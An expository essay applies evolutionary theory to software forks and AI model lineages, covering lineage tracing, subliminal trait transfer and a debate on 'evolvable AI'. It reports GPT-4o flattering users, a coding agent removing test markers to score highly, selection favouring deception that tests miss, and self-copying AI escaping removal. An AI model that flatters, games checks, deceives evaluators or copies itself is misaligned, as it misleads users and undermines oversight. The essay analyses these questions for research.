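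It is harder to say how strong selection is. On GitHub, a fork had a slightly better than even chance of outliving an active original. If forkers could reliably tell which changes were needed, forks should do much better, especially since the researchers counted only those that had already attracted some interest or work. In Businge and colleagues' survey, 76% of forks had begun as one person's decision. Many such projects probably end for reasons that have little to do with the code, such as that person getting a new job or losing interest. So although many forks end, selection for better code may be weak. To measure it, researchers would need to record each fork's early traits and how long it lasted.

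Selection between a project and its fork also has less effect when the two exchange code. Suppose the original has 80% of the users and handles 10 requests per second, while the fork has 20% and handles 15. The average across users is 11 requests per second.

| What happens next | Fork's share of users | Average speed | Selection effect | Transmission effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users move to the fork | 40% | 12 | 1 | 0 |
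| The original's maintainers copy the improvement | 20% | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 40% | 15 | 1 | 3 |

When the original project copies a fork's improvement, all of its users benefit at once, while migration helps only those who switch. Copying also removes the fork's advantage, so users have less reason to leave. Most forks and originals exchange little or no code, so this probably matters only in a minority of project families. The licences let Redis copy from Valkey but not the reverse, so Valkey's improvements could keep spreading through Redis even if Valkey lost its own users.

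## Do AI models inherit traits from the models they are built from?

A software fork starts as an exact copy of its parent's code. An AI model can start the same way, because its weights are a file that can be copied. Developers also build new models from old ones without copying the whole file. The table lists the main routes.

| Route | What passes to the new model | Number of parents |
|---|---|---|
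| Exact copying | Every weight | One |
| Fine-tuning | The parent's weights, as a starting point | One |
| Merging | A mixture of several models' weights | Two or more |
| Distillation | The teacher's outputs, which the student learns to imitate | One or more teachers, plus any model the student starts from |
| Following a published recipe | The design, the training settings and the choice of data | No parent in the sense of shared weights |

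### Copying the weights or following the recipe

A developer who copies the file of a model's weights gets the same model, and a computer can check in seconds that no digit has changed. Many developers then quantize the copy, rounding its weights so that it fits on a smaller machine. This loses some accuracy, but the model is still recognisably the same.

Training a model from a published recipe is more like building a shop from the manual without a working shop to copy. Meta released its first LLaMA models in early 2023 with a paper describing their design, training settings and mixture of texts, but did not publish the texts themselves. Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, at the University of California, Berkeley, followed the published settings and trained on RedPajama, a public imitation of Meta's collection of texts. Their OpenLLaMA models scored about as well as the originals on most of the standard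 tests Geng and Liu reported.

OpenLLaMA also had a fault that an exact copy of LLaMA would not have had. The first version's tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for the model, merged consecutive spaces into one. This hardly matters in ordinary prose, but programmers use runs of spaces to lay out code, so the models were unsuitable for writing it.

Following LLaMA's training recipe exactly would not have reproduced its weights, because training starts from random numbers. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that small changes in the starting weights can send training along a different path, which makes a model's training history hard to replicate. Two models trained from the same recipe can therefore have similar abilities but entirely different weights. An adapter trained for one will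 not work on the other, and traits that depend on the details of the weights may not carry over. Recipes pass on general abilities and designs, which is how nearly all current language models inherited the transformer architecture.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Most developers start from someone else's weights. They often share the result on Hugging Face, the largest website for publishing AI models, where they can record which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these records to draw family trees from data on 1.86 million models. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 members over five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 children, 13 of them quantized copies, and only two of the 18 have children of their own. Some other families are nearly 40 generations deep.

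The researchers then tested whether related models resemble each other. They compared the models' metadata, a short structured text that lists details such as task, languages, licence and software. They measured how far each pair of texts used the same terms, giving more weight to rare ones. Models in the same family were much more similar than random pairs, and similarity fell as the relationship became more distant.

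Models fine-tuned from the same parent (siblings) resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random mutation would not produce this. Suppose a model's description has ten entries and each child differs from its parent in two of them on average. Two siblings would differ from each other in four entries on average if they changed different ones, but in none if they made the same changes.

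| How the children change | Entries shared with the parent | Entries shared with a sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Each entry has a 20% chance of changing, independently | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| All children make one change in common, and the rest is random | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| All children make the same two changes | 8.0 | 10.0 |

If models built from the same parent change at random, they end up further from each other than from the parent, because each has its own changes. They end up closer to each other than to the parent only if they share a large part of their changes, which implies that something pushes them in the same direction.

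Licences tended to change in one direction between parent and child models. The licence changed in 14.98% of 320,065 parent-child links, or about 48,000. Laufer and colleagues looked for the ordering of the 20 most common licences that best fitted these changes, and 84.26% of the changes went from an earlier licence in that ordering to a later one. Restrictive licences, such as those Google and Meta wrote for their own models, were mostly near the start. Permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0, and "copyleft" licences, which require derived works to stay open, mostly came later. Tasks changed in 23% of links, and 95% of those changes fitted a single ordering of tasks.

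An ordering chosen to fit data will always fit that data better than chance. With three licences and random directions of change between each pair, the best ordering would fit about 92% of the directions on average. With 20 licences it would fit far fewer, though still more than half. The actual ordering fitted 94% of the 140 directions, so the drift is very unlikely to result only from choosing the ordering to fit the data.

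This is good evidence of directed variation, in the sense that the changes lean consistently one way, but weaker evidence that each developer intended the result. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of its terms, yet when a child of a Gemma model has a different licence, the new licence is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such requirement. Some developers may want fewer restrictions, while others may enter a familiar licence without reading the parent's. A change between parent and child belongs to the transmission effect, so the drift is not evidence of selection. Evidence of selection would be that models with permissive licences have more children.

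The main limitation is that Laufer and colleagues compared descriptions of models, not their weights or behaviour. Betley and colleagues' model turned hostile after training on insecure code, but its description could have been almost the same as its parent's. Related models can also have similar descriptions for reasons that have little to do with the models themselves. About 30% of derived models have documentation that seems, from its wording, to be written by software, which produces the same phrases every time. A fine-tuned model's metadata also includes a tag naming its parent. Siblings share this tag and original models have none, so if the comparison included it, siblings would look more alike than they are.

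The trees also include only the links that developers recorded. The analysis of resemblance left out merged models, quantized copies and adapters. It also treats two sizes of a developer's model as unrelated if the developer trained them separately, although they probably share most of their training recipe.

### Inferring ancestry from the weights

When developers do not record a model's parent, or record the wrong one, the weights can supply evidence. Comparing two models' weights easily shows that they are related, but not which came first, because the distance from A to B is the same as the distance from B to A. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) solve this by adding a third member of the family, which they call a witness.

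A model can be represented as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. Fine-tuning moves a child model away from its parent, and children trained for different purposes usually move in directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. From one child, the directions to its parent and its sibling are closer together, because moving towards the sibling also means moving partly back towards the parent.

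The cosine of the angle measures this, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Put the parent at (0, 0), one child at (3, 0) and the other at (0, 4). From the parent, the cosine between the two children is 0. From the first child, the cosine between the parent and the sibling is 3/5, or 0.6, and from the second it is 4/5, or 0.8. The parent is the point with the lowest figure. In general,

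$$C_{\text{parent}} = \rho, \qquad C_{\text{child}} = \frac{\lambda - \rho}{\sqrt{\lambda^2 + 1 - 2\lambda\rho}}$$

where $\rho$ is the cosine between the two children's changes and $\lambda$ is the length of the child's change divided by the length of the witness's. The rule picks the true parent whenever $\rho$ is less than $\lambda/2$. It can fail if the two children changed in much the same way, or if one changed far less than the other.

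Li and colleagues tested the rule on 176 language models in 16 families. Given a parent, its child and one witness, the rule identified the parent in 95.3% of cases, compared with 76.9% and 74.4% for two older methods that give each model a single score. Averaging over all available witnesses raised the rule's accuracy to 99.4%. A variant that compares only the main directions of change found the original model in all 16 families, while the older methods found it in three. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from developers' declarations on Hugging Face, so errors in those declarations would affect the score.

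The method requires knowing in advance which models belong to the same family. An existing test that compares outputs can identify this fairly well. On the same models, it found 146 of 160 true relationships and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. For each comparison, the method also needs a third related model and access to all the weights.

A missing ancestor causes a more serious problem. Suppose the parent at the origin has been deleted and three of its children remain, at distances 3, 4 and 5 in perpendicular directions. The rule for finding the original model would choose the child at distance 3, which has the lowest average cosine, although all three are siblings. Li and colleagues have a separate test for telling siblings from parent and child, but its average accuracy on the two kinds of pair is only 82.4%. They also tested mainly models derived directly from the original,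 so it is unknown how well the method works on large trees with many generations.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, infer models' ancestry without access to their weights. Their method needs only a model's ratings of how probable given answers are, which some commercial services report. Fine-tuning raises a model's ratings of its training examples, and its children inherit part of that rise. Suppose that a base model has a child G, trained on arithmetic, and that G has two children, C for translation and D for summaries. Each round of training raises the rating for its own task by one point. The method looks for C's parent by comparing C with each candidate.

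| Candidate | Arithmetic | Translation | Summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The score is the largest rise minus the larger of the second-largest rise and the largest fall. It is highest when C differs from the candidate by only one round of training. The program then chooses the tree with the highest total score.

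On 25 small trees of seven or nine models, this method found the right parent 74% of the time with the actual training examples and 56% of the time with other examples of the same kind. Choosing at random would succeed about 17% of the time in a seven-model tree. The researchers excluded merging and assumed that no model was missing and that they knew the original model and every task used in training. Outsiders investigating a commercial model will seldom know all this, so 56% is probably closer to what they could expect, and may be too high.

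Shang and colleagues used repeated fine-tuning to build families of models spanning four generations. They then trained a program to score how well a model's behaviour, combined with the recorded change in its weights, matched that of a supposed ancestor. In families of small image classifiers, scores clustered at 0.83–0.88 for parents, 0.54–0.57 for grandparents and 0.39–0.45 for great-grandparents, compared with 0–0.20 for unrelated models. Inheritance is evidently detectable after three generations, but the rate of decline is harder to interpret because the researchers trained the program to give direct parents high scores and other pairs low ones.

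Weights are much better evidence of descent than the traits of cornets or kettles. Two developers may independently train models to translate Welsh, but the models will not end up with the same billions of weights. Because models can share traits without sharing weights, though, weights may not reveal inheritance by other routes. If a developer takes one company's model and distils another company's model into it, the resulting weights will show the first model as an ancestor but may show no trace of the second.

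### Merging

Merging gives a model two or more parents. In the simplest form of merging, the developer averages the parents' weights. The parents normally need a common ancestor, because the weights of two models trained separately from scratch do not correspond to each other, even if the models have the same design. Laufer and colleagues found that merges are considerably rarer than other kinds of descent, but they expect that if merging spreads, it could link nearly all the separate family trees on Hugging Face into a single network.

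Li and colleagues merged two descendants of the same original model in 50/50 and 25/75 proportions. With one witness, their method recognised the merged model as a descendant of the original about 96% of the time, but it did not identify which two models had been merged. Merging makes descent hard to trace, as borrowing between makers of instruments or looms does, because lines of descent join as well as branch and no longer form a tree.

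There is no natural way to divide credit for the laser printer among its many sources. Merged models are easier to analyse in this respect because the developer sets each parent's exact share, and these shares could be used to divide credit in the Price equation. However, they are shares of the weights, and a parent that supplies a quarter of the weights may supply more or less than a quarter of any particular ability.

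*Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that deliberately imitates biology. It merges parent models to create offspring, makes small random changes to the weights, favours the models that perform best and passes on experience from parents to offspring. The program handled populations of up to 40 models, and with only 200 examples of each new task it produced models that performed up to 54.8% better than the best model in the starting population. Such a population meets all three conditions for evolution by selection more plainly than any other in this account. But the case is artificial, because the program breeds models for chosen tasks, and developers mostly improve models by training them rather than by making random changes.

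### Traits that pass through distillation

Distillation is meant to pass abilities from one model to another. A small model trained on a large model's worked solutions can learn to solve similar problems without copying the large model's weights. The developer chooses the examples and can leave out answers that show unwanted traits, so distillation seems to let people filter what the small model inherits.

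Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that the filter can fail, and named the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment. The researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a student model on the numbers, which contain no reference to cats. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat" and writes in the same gushing style as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small open model from Alibaba. Another group found it in a small open model from Google.

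*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that subliminal learning appears most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model. A plausible reason is that both start with nearly the same weights, so training the student to reproduce the teacher's numbers moves its weights toward the teacher's weights, which also passes on the love of cats. This would not apply to a student that started with different weights. But the paper also reports newer work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the teacher was asked about a broad range of subjects, so a common ancestor helps but may not be necessary.

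*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that traits fall into clusters, and that a student trained on data for one trait often becomes more inclined to related traits too. This resembles pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, and it makes the student's traits harder to predict from the teacher's instructions.

It is unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains an adapter instead of all the weights. If that is right, hidden inheritance depends on the fine-tuning method, and developers might avoid it by choosing another. The paper studies open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot check directly whether the explanation holds for GPT-4o.

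These experiments also used traits that are easy to plant and measure, such as a preference for cats, rather than complicated habits of reasoning. Still, they show that inspecting the training data is not always enough to tell what a student model will inherit. Similarly, a franchise owner may copy features of a shop without knowing which ones matter.

### Does the design of AI models evolve as organisms do?

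A model's architecture, the structure of its calculations, is usually passed on as a recipe, through papers and shared code. Spiro (2026), an independent researcher, claims in the preprint *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* that architectures change according to the same statistical laws as living things.

The main evidence comes from ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or change one part of a model and see how its performance changes. Spiro collected 935 ablations from 161 papers, 140 by hand and 795 with an AI model, and treated the change in performance as a change in fitness. If removing a part lowers a model's score from 80 to 76, the effect is −4/80, or −5%. Of the 568 ablations that removed a part completely, 68% made the model worse, 19% made little difference and 13% improved it.

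Spiro compared these effects with those of mutations in viruses, yeast, fruit flies, mice and humans, among others. In all of them, most effects are small, a few are very large, and harmful effects are far more common than beneficial ones. In the main comparison, 3% to 5% of mutations are beneficial. Spiro takes the higher figure for AI, 13%, as a measure of how much engineers' foresight adds to blind search.

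This definition of fitness differs from the Price equation's, which is a member's relative success in leaving offspring or growing. A part can raise a test score without any later model copying it, and developers may drop a useful part because it runs badly on their chips. Spiro's data include no count of descendants, so they cannot show selection among architectures.

An ablation is also a poor counterpart to a mutation, because it removes a part that engineers chose to include, whereas a mutation introduces a new variant in an offspring. Researchers usually publish ablations to show that their new part helps, so removal unsurprisingly does harm in most cases. When removal improves a model, the part probably should not have been there, so these improvements hardly measure foresight.

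The 13% figure is also doubtful. None of the 140 ablations that Spiro collected by hand improved performance, compared with 15.3% of those the AI model extracted. Spiro attributes this difference to the hand-collected set being too narrow. But if the AI model sometimes mistook an error rate for a score, it would have recorded removals that hurt performance as improvements. Ruling this out would require checking a sample by hand.

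Measurements of individual mutations were available for only two of the eight biological cases in the comparison, so Spiro generated artificial data for the other six from published summaries. A parameter describing the shape of the distribution of harmful effects is 0.65 for AI, compared with about 0.4 for fruit flies, 0.3 for mice and 0.2 for humans. The AI value is slightly above the biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, although Spiro says it falls within that range.

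Spiro also counted 125 named architectures from 2012 to 2024. The running total followed an S-shaped curve that would level off at about 142, with bursts of new designs in 2017 and 2021. A smooth curve usually fits a running total well, because the total can only rise. The count also includes only designs that are well known enough to list, and recent designs have had less time to become well known, so the curve would flatten even if invention had not slowed.

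Spiro lists 14 features that different groups invented three to five times, including attention and gating, which lets a network control how much of a signal passes on. Under a stricter rule that required different fields of application and no shared authors, attention still had four origins. If these were independent, similar problems were leading engineers to similar solutions, as they led Périnet to a second kind of piston valve. But some of these inventions may well have been borrowed, since AI researchers read one another's papers across fields, and Spiro accepts that the counts are upper limits.

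Even a perfect statistical match would not show what process produced the pattern. Removing parts at random from an airliner or a large program would probably also do harm far more often than good, and Spiro concedes that the distribution of effects alone could reflect any system made of modules. So the argument depends on the three patterns occurring together. But each has an ordinary engineering explanation, and Nelson and Winter's simulated economy showed how closely a formula can fit data from a process other than the one it assumes. A direct test would follow every new architecture forwards in time, including those nobody copied, and record its features and how many later designs copied it.

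## Who selects among AI models, and which precedent does that resemble?

People determine how many copies an AI model leaves by choosing which models to keep, sell, use and build on. They make these choices at four stages, each of which resembles a precedent in the history of firms or software.

While training a model, developers save copies, try different settings, test the resulting versions and keep a few. This is selection inside a firm, like a factory manager trying three ways of arranging the work and keeping the fastest. Outsiders usually see only the version the firm finally chooses.

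The firm then decides which versions to offer and when to withdraw them. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days because many had complained. A retail chain makes a similar decision when it replaces one of its shops with a better one, even if the old shop was not losing customers.

Users and businesses choose among AI products, which is market selection. Their choice depends on the model's traits, but also on price, the phone or office software the product comes with, and contracts they have already signed. A model can therefore gain users for reasons unrelated to its traits, just as a bakery beside a railway station can earn more without baking better bread.

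Finally, anyone can build on an open model, whose weights the developer has published. This resembles forking software, because copying costs almost nothing and the original developer cannot take the copies back. A popular model doesn't necessarily start a long lineage. Most models built from Granite 3.1, for example, have had no models built from them.

### How assistants become more agreeable

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had started to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI later said the changes had included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Trials with a small share of users had gone well, although some of OpenAI's own testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off.

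The Price equation can separate the two ways such a trait spreads. In a hypothetical example, three assistants share a market, and each has an agreement score, which is the percentage of users' false statements it accepts.

| Invented assistant | Users before | Users after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 45% | 20 | 30 |
| B | 30% | 40% | 40 | 40 |
| C | 20% | 15% | 10 | 20 |

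Average agreement, weighted by users, rises from 24 to 32.5. It would have reached 26.5 if users had moved but no developer had retrained, so the selection effect is 2.5 points. Retraining at A and C contributes the other 6 points, about 70% of the rise.

Much of what the market figures count as retraining may be selection inside a firm. Suppose that A's developers trained four candidates, which scored 14, 18, 26 and 30, and kept the last because trial users rated it highest. The candidates average 22, so training added 2 points to A's old score of 20 and the choice among candidates added 8. C's developers simply trained their model on the new A's answers. Weighting each change by the assistant's new share of users gives:

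| Source of the rise | Points |
|---|---|
| Users moving between assistants | 2.5 |
| A's choice among its candidates | 3.6 |
| A's training of the candidates | 0.9 |
| C's training on A's answers | 1.5 |

Selection now accounts for 6.1 of the 8.5 points, compared with 2.5 when only the market counted. Users' preference for agreement drove both kinds of selection, but most of its effect came through the trial ratings. Doing this calculation for real assistants would require each version's usage share and its score on a common test, and companies seldom publish usage shares.

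Retraining may well matter even more in practice, since a company can change every customer's assistant within days. But someone who has downloaded an open model keeps the old version until they decide to replace it, so a new version spreads only as people adopt it.

### Does competition produce selfish models?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition will favour much worse traits than flattery. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that rival companies and armies will hand more and more work to AI systems, and that the systems that spread will be those that deceive others and gain power.

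In Boudry and Friederich's summary, Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because there are many of them, they differ in fitness, and people keep and copy some of their features. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures. Animals mainly help relatives or those likely to return the favour, and Hendrycks expects neither reason to apply between humans and AI systems far superior to them. AI generations are also very short, so selection could act quickly.

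Hendrycks's argument depends on a careful developer with a slightly less capable model losing ground to a reckless one. The evidence on firms weakens this step, because more productive manufacturers grew little faster than the rest. A careful developer could therefore survive for a long time in a market like theirs.

Selection among AI suppliers may be faster than in manufacturing, because a business that reaches a model over the internet can change suppliers more easily than a car maker can change steel mills. In American retailing, newcomers that were much better replaced existing businesses quickly. Competition can also change products without any customer switching, which is a transmission effect. For example, a manager who fears losing customers may shorten the safety tests or train for higher ratings. Most change in manufacturing came from inside existing plants, so the pressures Hendrycks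 describes are more likely to act this way.

If selection happens through managers, the result depends on what they and their customers want. Boudry and Friederich compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, two other risky technologies, and conclude that ruthless competition between companies need not produce ruthless products. Airlines want safe aircraft, and few people want a disobedient assistant. But an air crash is obvious, whereas a buyer may not notice that an assistant is misleading them. Competition therefore gives developers a reason to fix a fault only if customers or testers can detect it.

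### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the virus researcher Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry warned about "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The paper's abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes.

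Their precedents for ecosystems include Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody selects which programs survive, and the programs evolve parasites, parasites of parasites, and deception. Simple organisms can also manipulate more intelligent ones, as the rabies virus does with mammals, so the three think danger could arise before human-level intelligence.

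Farmers selected cattle for milk and maize for large cobs, traits that do not affect whether humans can control the animal or plant, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability. According to a figure caption in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, this "may erode control and weaken the alignment", meaning the fit between a system's behaviour and human aims. In the Price equation's terms, controllability would fall if the more capable candidates also tended to be less controllable, even if developers never considered controllability when choosing.

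The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in a letter to PNAS and at greater length on his own site. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* argues that people have been domesticating AI throughout its history. Companies, regulators and consumers press for obedient and helpful systems, sometimes to the point of flattery. Boudry points out that people have bred chess programs for strength for decades, and that the programs now far surpass the best human players without having become harder to control.

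Chess programs are a weak precedent because strength at chess doesn't help a program evade control. A developer who selects for skill at writing code and operating computers is selecting for abilities that would help. A language model's traits are also not cleanly separated from one another, as Betley and colleagues' experiment with insecure code showed. AI developers may therefore not share the farmers' luck in breeding for traits unrelated to control, though none of this shows that more capable models are less controllable in general.

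Boudry also disputes how close AI research has come to an ecosystem. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 program that keeps an archive of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software by themselves. The program picks an agent, has a language model rewrite it, tests the result and adds it to the archive if it works. Boudry correctly answers that this program is doing breeding, because success on coding tests chosen by humans largely determines which agents reproduce.

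### Many breeders

Open models are a harder case for him. The PNAS paper objects that anyone can copy and modify them cheaply, so users, hobbyists and competitors all shape which ones succeed, and that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Platforms may select for content that keeps people watching, and criminals for models that help with attacks, whatever the original developer selected for.

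Boudry replies that selection still counts as breeding when many people do it. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, often without any plan, produced the crops and dogs of medieval Europe. Their tastes differed, and he thinks similar variety makes it less likely that all AI models will converge on one selfish type. When criminals select a model for attacks, the harm comes from what the criminals want, much as cigarettes are addictive because tobacco companies designed them to be.

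Software forks support parts of both positions. People start forks, often alone, and development stops when they lose interest, unlike in Tierra. But Redis Inc. could not stop other companies from continuing its old code as Valkey. Humans also control the reproduction of open models, but those humans may not include the developer who tested the model for safety. An article on Human Progress judges domestication by control over reproduction, and so counts house cats as only partly domesticated. Open models resemble cats more than cattle, except that each copy needs a computer that somebody is paying for.

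### What testing cannot show

In *Reply to Boudry* (PNAS, 2 July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeding can go wrong even when humans control it, because developers can judge increasingly complex systems only by their behaviour. Behavioural tests can easily miss rare catastrophic failures.

Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation in 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations will show no failure about 90% of the time, because 0.9999^1,000 is about 0.90. Developers choosing between this model and a sound one would therefore usually see no difference in the test. If the model then holds a million conversations a day, it will fail badly about 100 times a day.

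Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that developers judge models mostly by behaviour, but adds that dog breeders did the same for millennia without knowing any genetics. The comparison leaves out how accurately each is copied. Puppies differ, so a dangerous quirk in one dog is mostly confined to that dog, whereas a rare fault in a model's weights is present in every copy. In this respect a widely used model is more like a franchise chain's template.

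Müller and colleagues and Boudry also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that a deceptive system gains leverage over people and could use it to become able to replicate, whether the deception evolved or came from training. Boudry says that language models only appear to deceive, because they learn from human writing and continue a story about a scheming AI accordingly. A moth's misleading wing pattern exists because it helped the moth's ancestors survive, but a deployed model's future does not depend on whether it fools anyone. He adds that AI companies retrain their models to remove deceptive behaviour.

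His last point undercuts the one before it. If companies retrain or discard the models they catch deceiving them, a model's future depends on whether its testers notice. This selection removes clumsy deception and leaves whatever the tests miss. The model need not intend any of this, just as the moth does not intend its pattern.

### If models copied themselves

Both sides accept that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to do so. They do not attribute these abilities to evolution, but think such abilities could start it.

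They take antibiotic resistance as the precedent for what would follow, because imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it. Suppose a million self-copying programs are at large and ten of them can evade removal. Each clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary programs and none of the evaders, and the survivors then multiply back to a million.

| Clean-ups | Evaders' share of the programs |
|---|---|
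| 0 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 91% |

Boudry accepts this reasoning and thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually escape into the wild. His precedent is the computer virus. Some viruses are built to alter their own code, yet decades of competition between virus writers and security companies have not led to catastrophe. This is somewhat reassuring, though few viruses have been able to devise new methods of attack on their own. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but objects to the PNAS reply's general appeal to precaution, because similar appeals have delayed vaccines and nuclear power, and people died as a result.

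The remaining dispute is mostly about how near the danger is. A third letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), proposes finding out by checking five things about each AI deployment: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether changes persist from one instance to the next, what produces variation, what rewards some variants over others, and which outside systems it can reach. The letter would also require developers to keep lineage records of prompts, stored memories, adapters and merges. Hugging Face's current records depend on what developers choose to declare.

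### Models that design their successors

The breeders in these arguments are people, but AI systems already do part of the work of building new ones. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers what happens if AI systems design their own successors while humans still decide how much computing each one gets. If $y_n(t)$ is the amount of program $n$ running in generation $t$, then

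$$y_n(t+1) = \sum_m Q_{nm}\, f_m\, y_m(t)$$

$Q_{nm}$ is the chance that program $m$ designs program $n$ as its successor. The fitness $f_m$ is the amount of computing that humans give to the successors of $m$. Programs form a tree in which no earlier program reappears.

In this model, fitness need not rise. If each program designs a slightly worse one, the whole population gets worse, because humans can choose only among the designs that exist. A program's own fitness also matters less in the long run than that of its descendants. Suppose program P has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have 1, while program R has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have 2. After ten generations, one unit of P has become 3 units and one unit of R has become 512. Customers and testers who judge the programs as they are now would choose P, even though R's line grows much larger.

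Harris shows that average fitness climbs to the highest level that any reachable design can approach, provided that this level is finite and every program meets a condition he calls η-locking. Under this condition, each program has at least a fixed chance, η, of leaving a locked copy, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself.

Locked copies can preserve a good design even when all the other successors it designs are bad. For example, suppose η is one tenth, and a program with a fitness of 2 designs successors with a fitness of 0.5. One unit of the program produces 0.2 units of locked copies and 1.8 units of bad successors. Ten generations later, the locked copies have grown to about 205 units, and the bad line has shrunk to about 0.002.

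No firm has ever met this condition, because outlets drift from their template and even the owner of a complex business cannot copy it reliably. Harris describes a biological counterpart, "survival of the flattest", in which a less fit type that tolerates copying errors can displace a fitter type that doesn't when such errors are common. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect.

Technologies come closer to meeting the condition, since a factory can keep making the same part from the same drawing. But the condition also requires the copy to keep succeeding at the same rate, and the wet process for making cement did not do so once fuel became expensive.

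AI models meet the copying part of the condition almost perfectly, because a developer can store a model's weights and run them unchanged years later. They fail the other part if users' needs change, or if the company stops running the old version, as OpenAI briefly did with GPT-4o. Harris's tree also leaves out merging and the reuse of parts from several earlier systems, both of which are normal in technology and already happen with AI models.

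The model also shows how deception could spread under human selection. Harris treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real ability and one from misleading the program's evaluators, and assumes that they vary independently. If the first part can reach 8 and the second 2, only programs with the maximum of both reach 10, and under η-locking the population converges on them. This result depends on deception raising fitness. If evaluators usually caught it and cut the program's computing, the second part would be negative and selection would favour honesty, as Boudry expects.

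Harris suggests allocating computing by objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for misleading people. In the GPT-4o case, this would have meant ignoring users' ratings. He accepts that programs could still exploit the tests, and the developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine reported an example. They had tasked it with stopping agents from making up results for tools they had not used, and one agent scored highly by removing the markers the test used to detect this.
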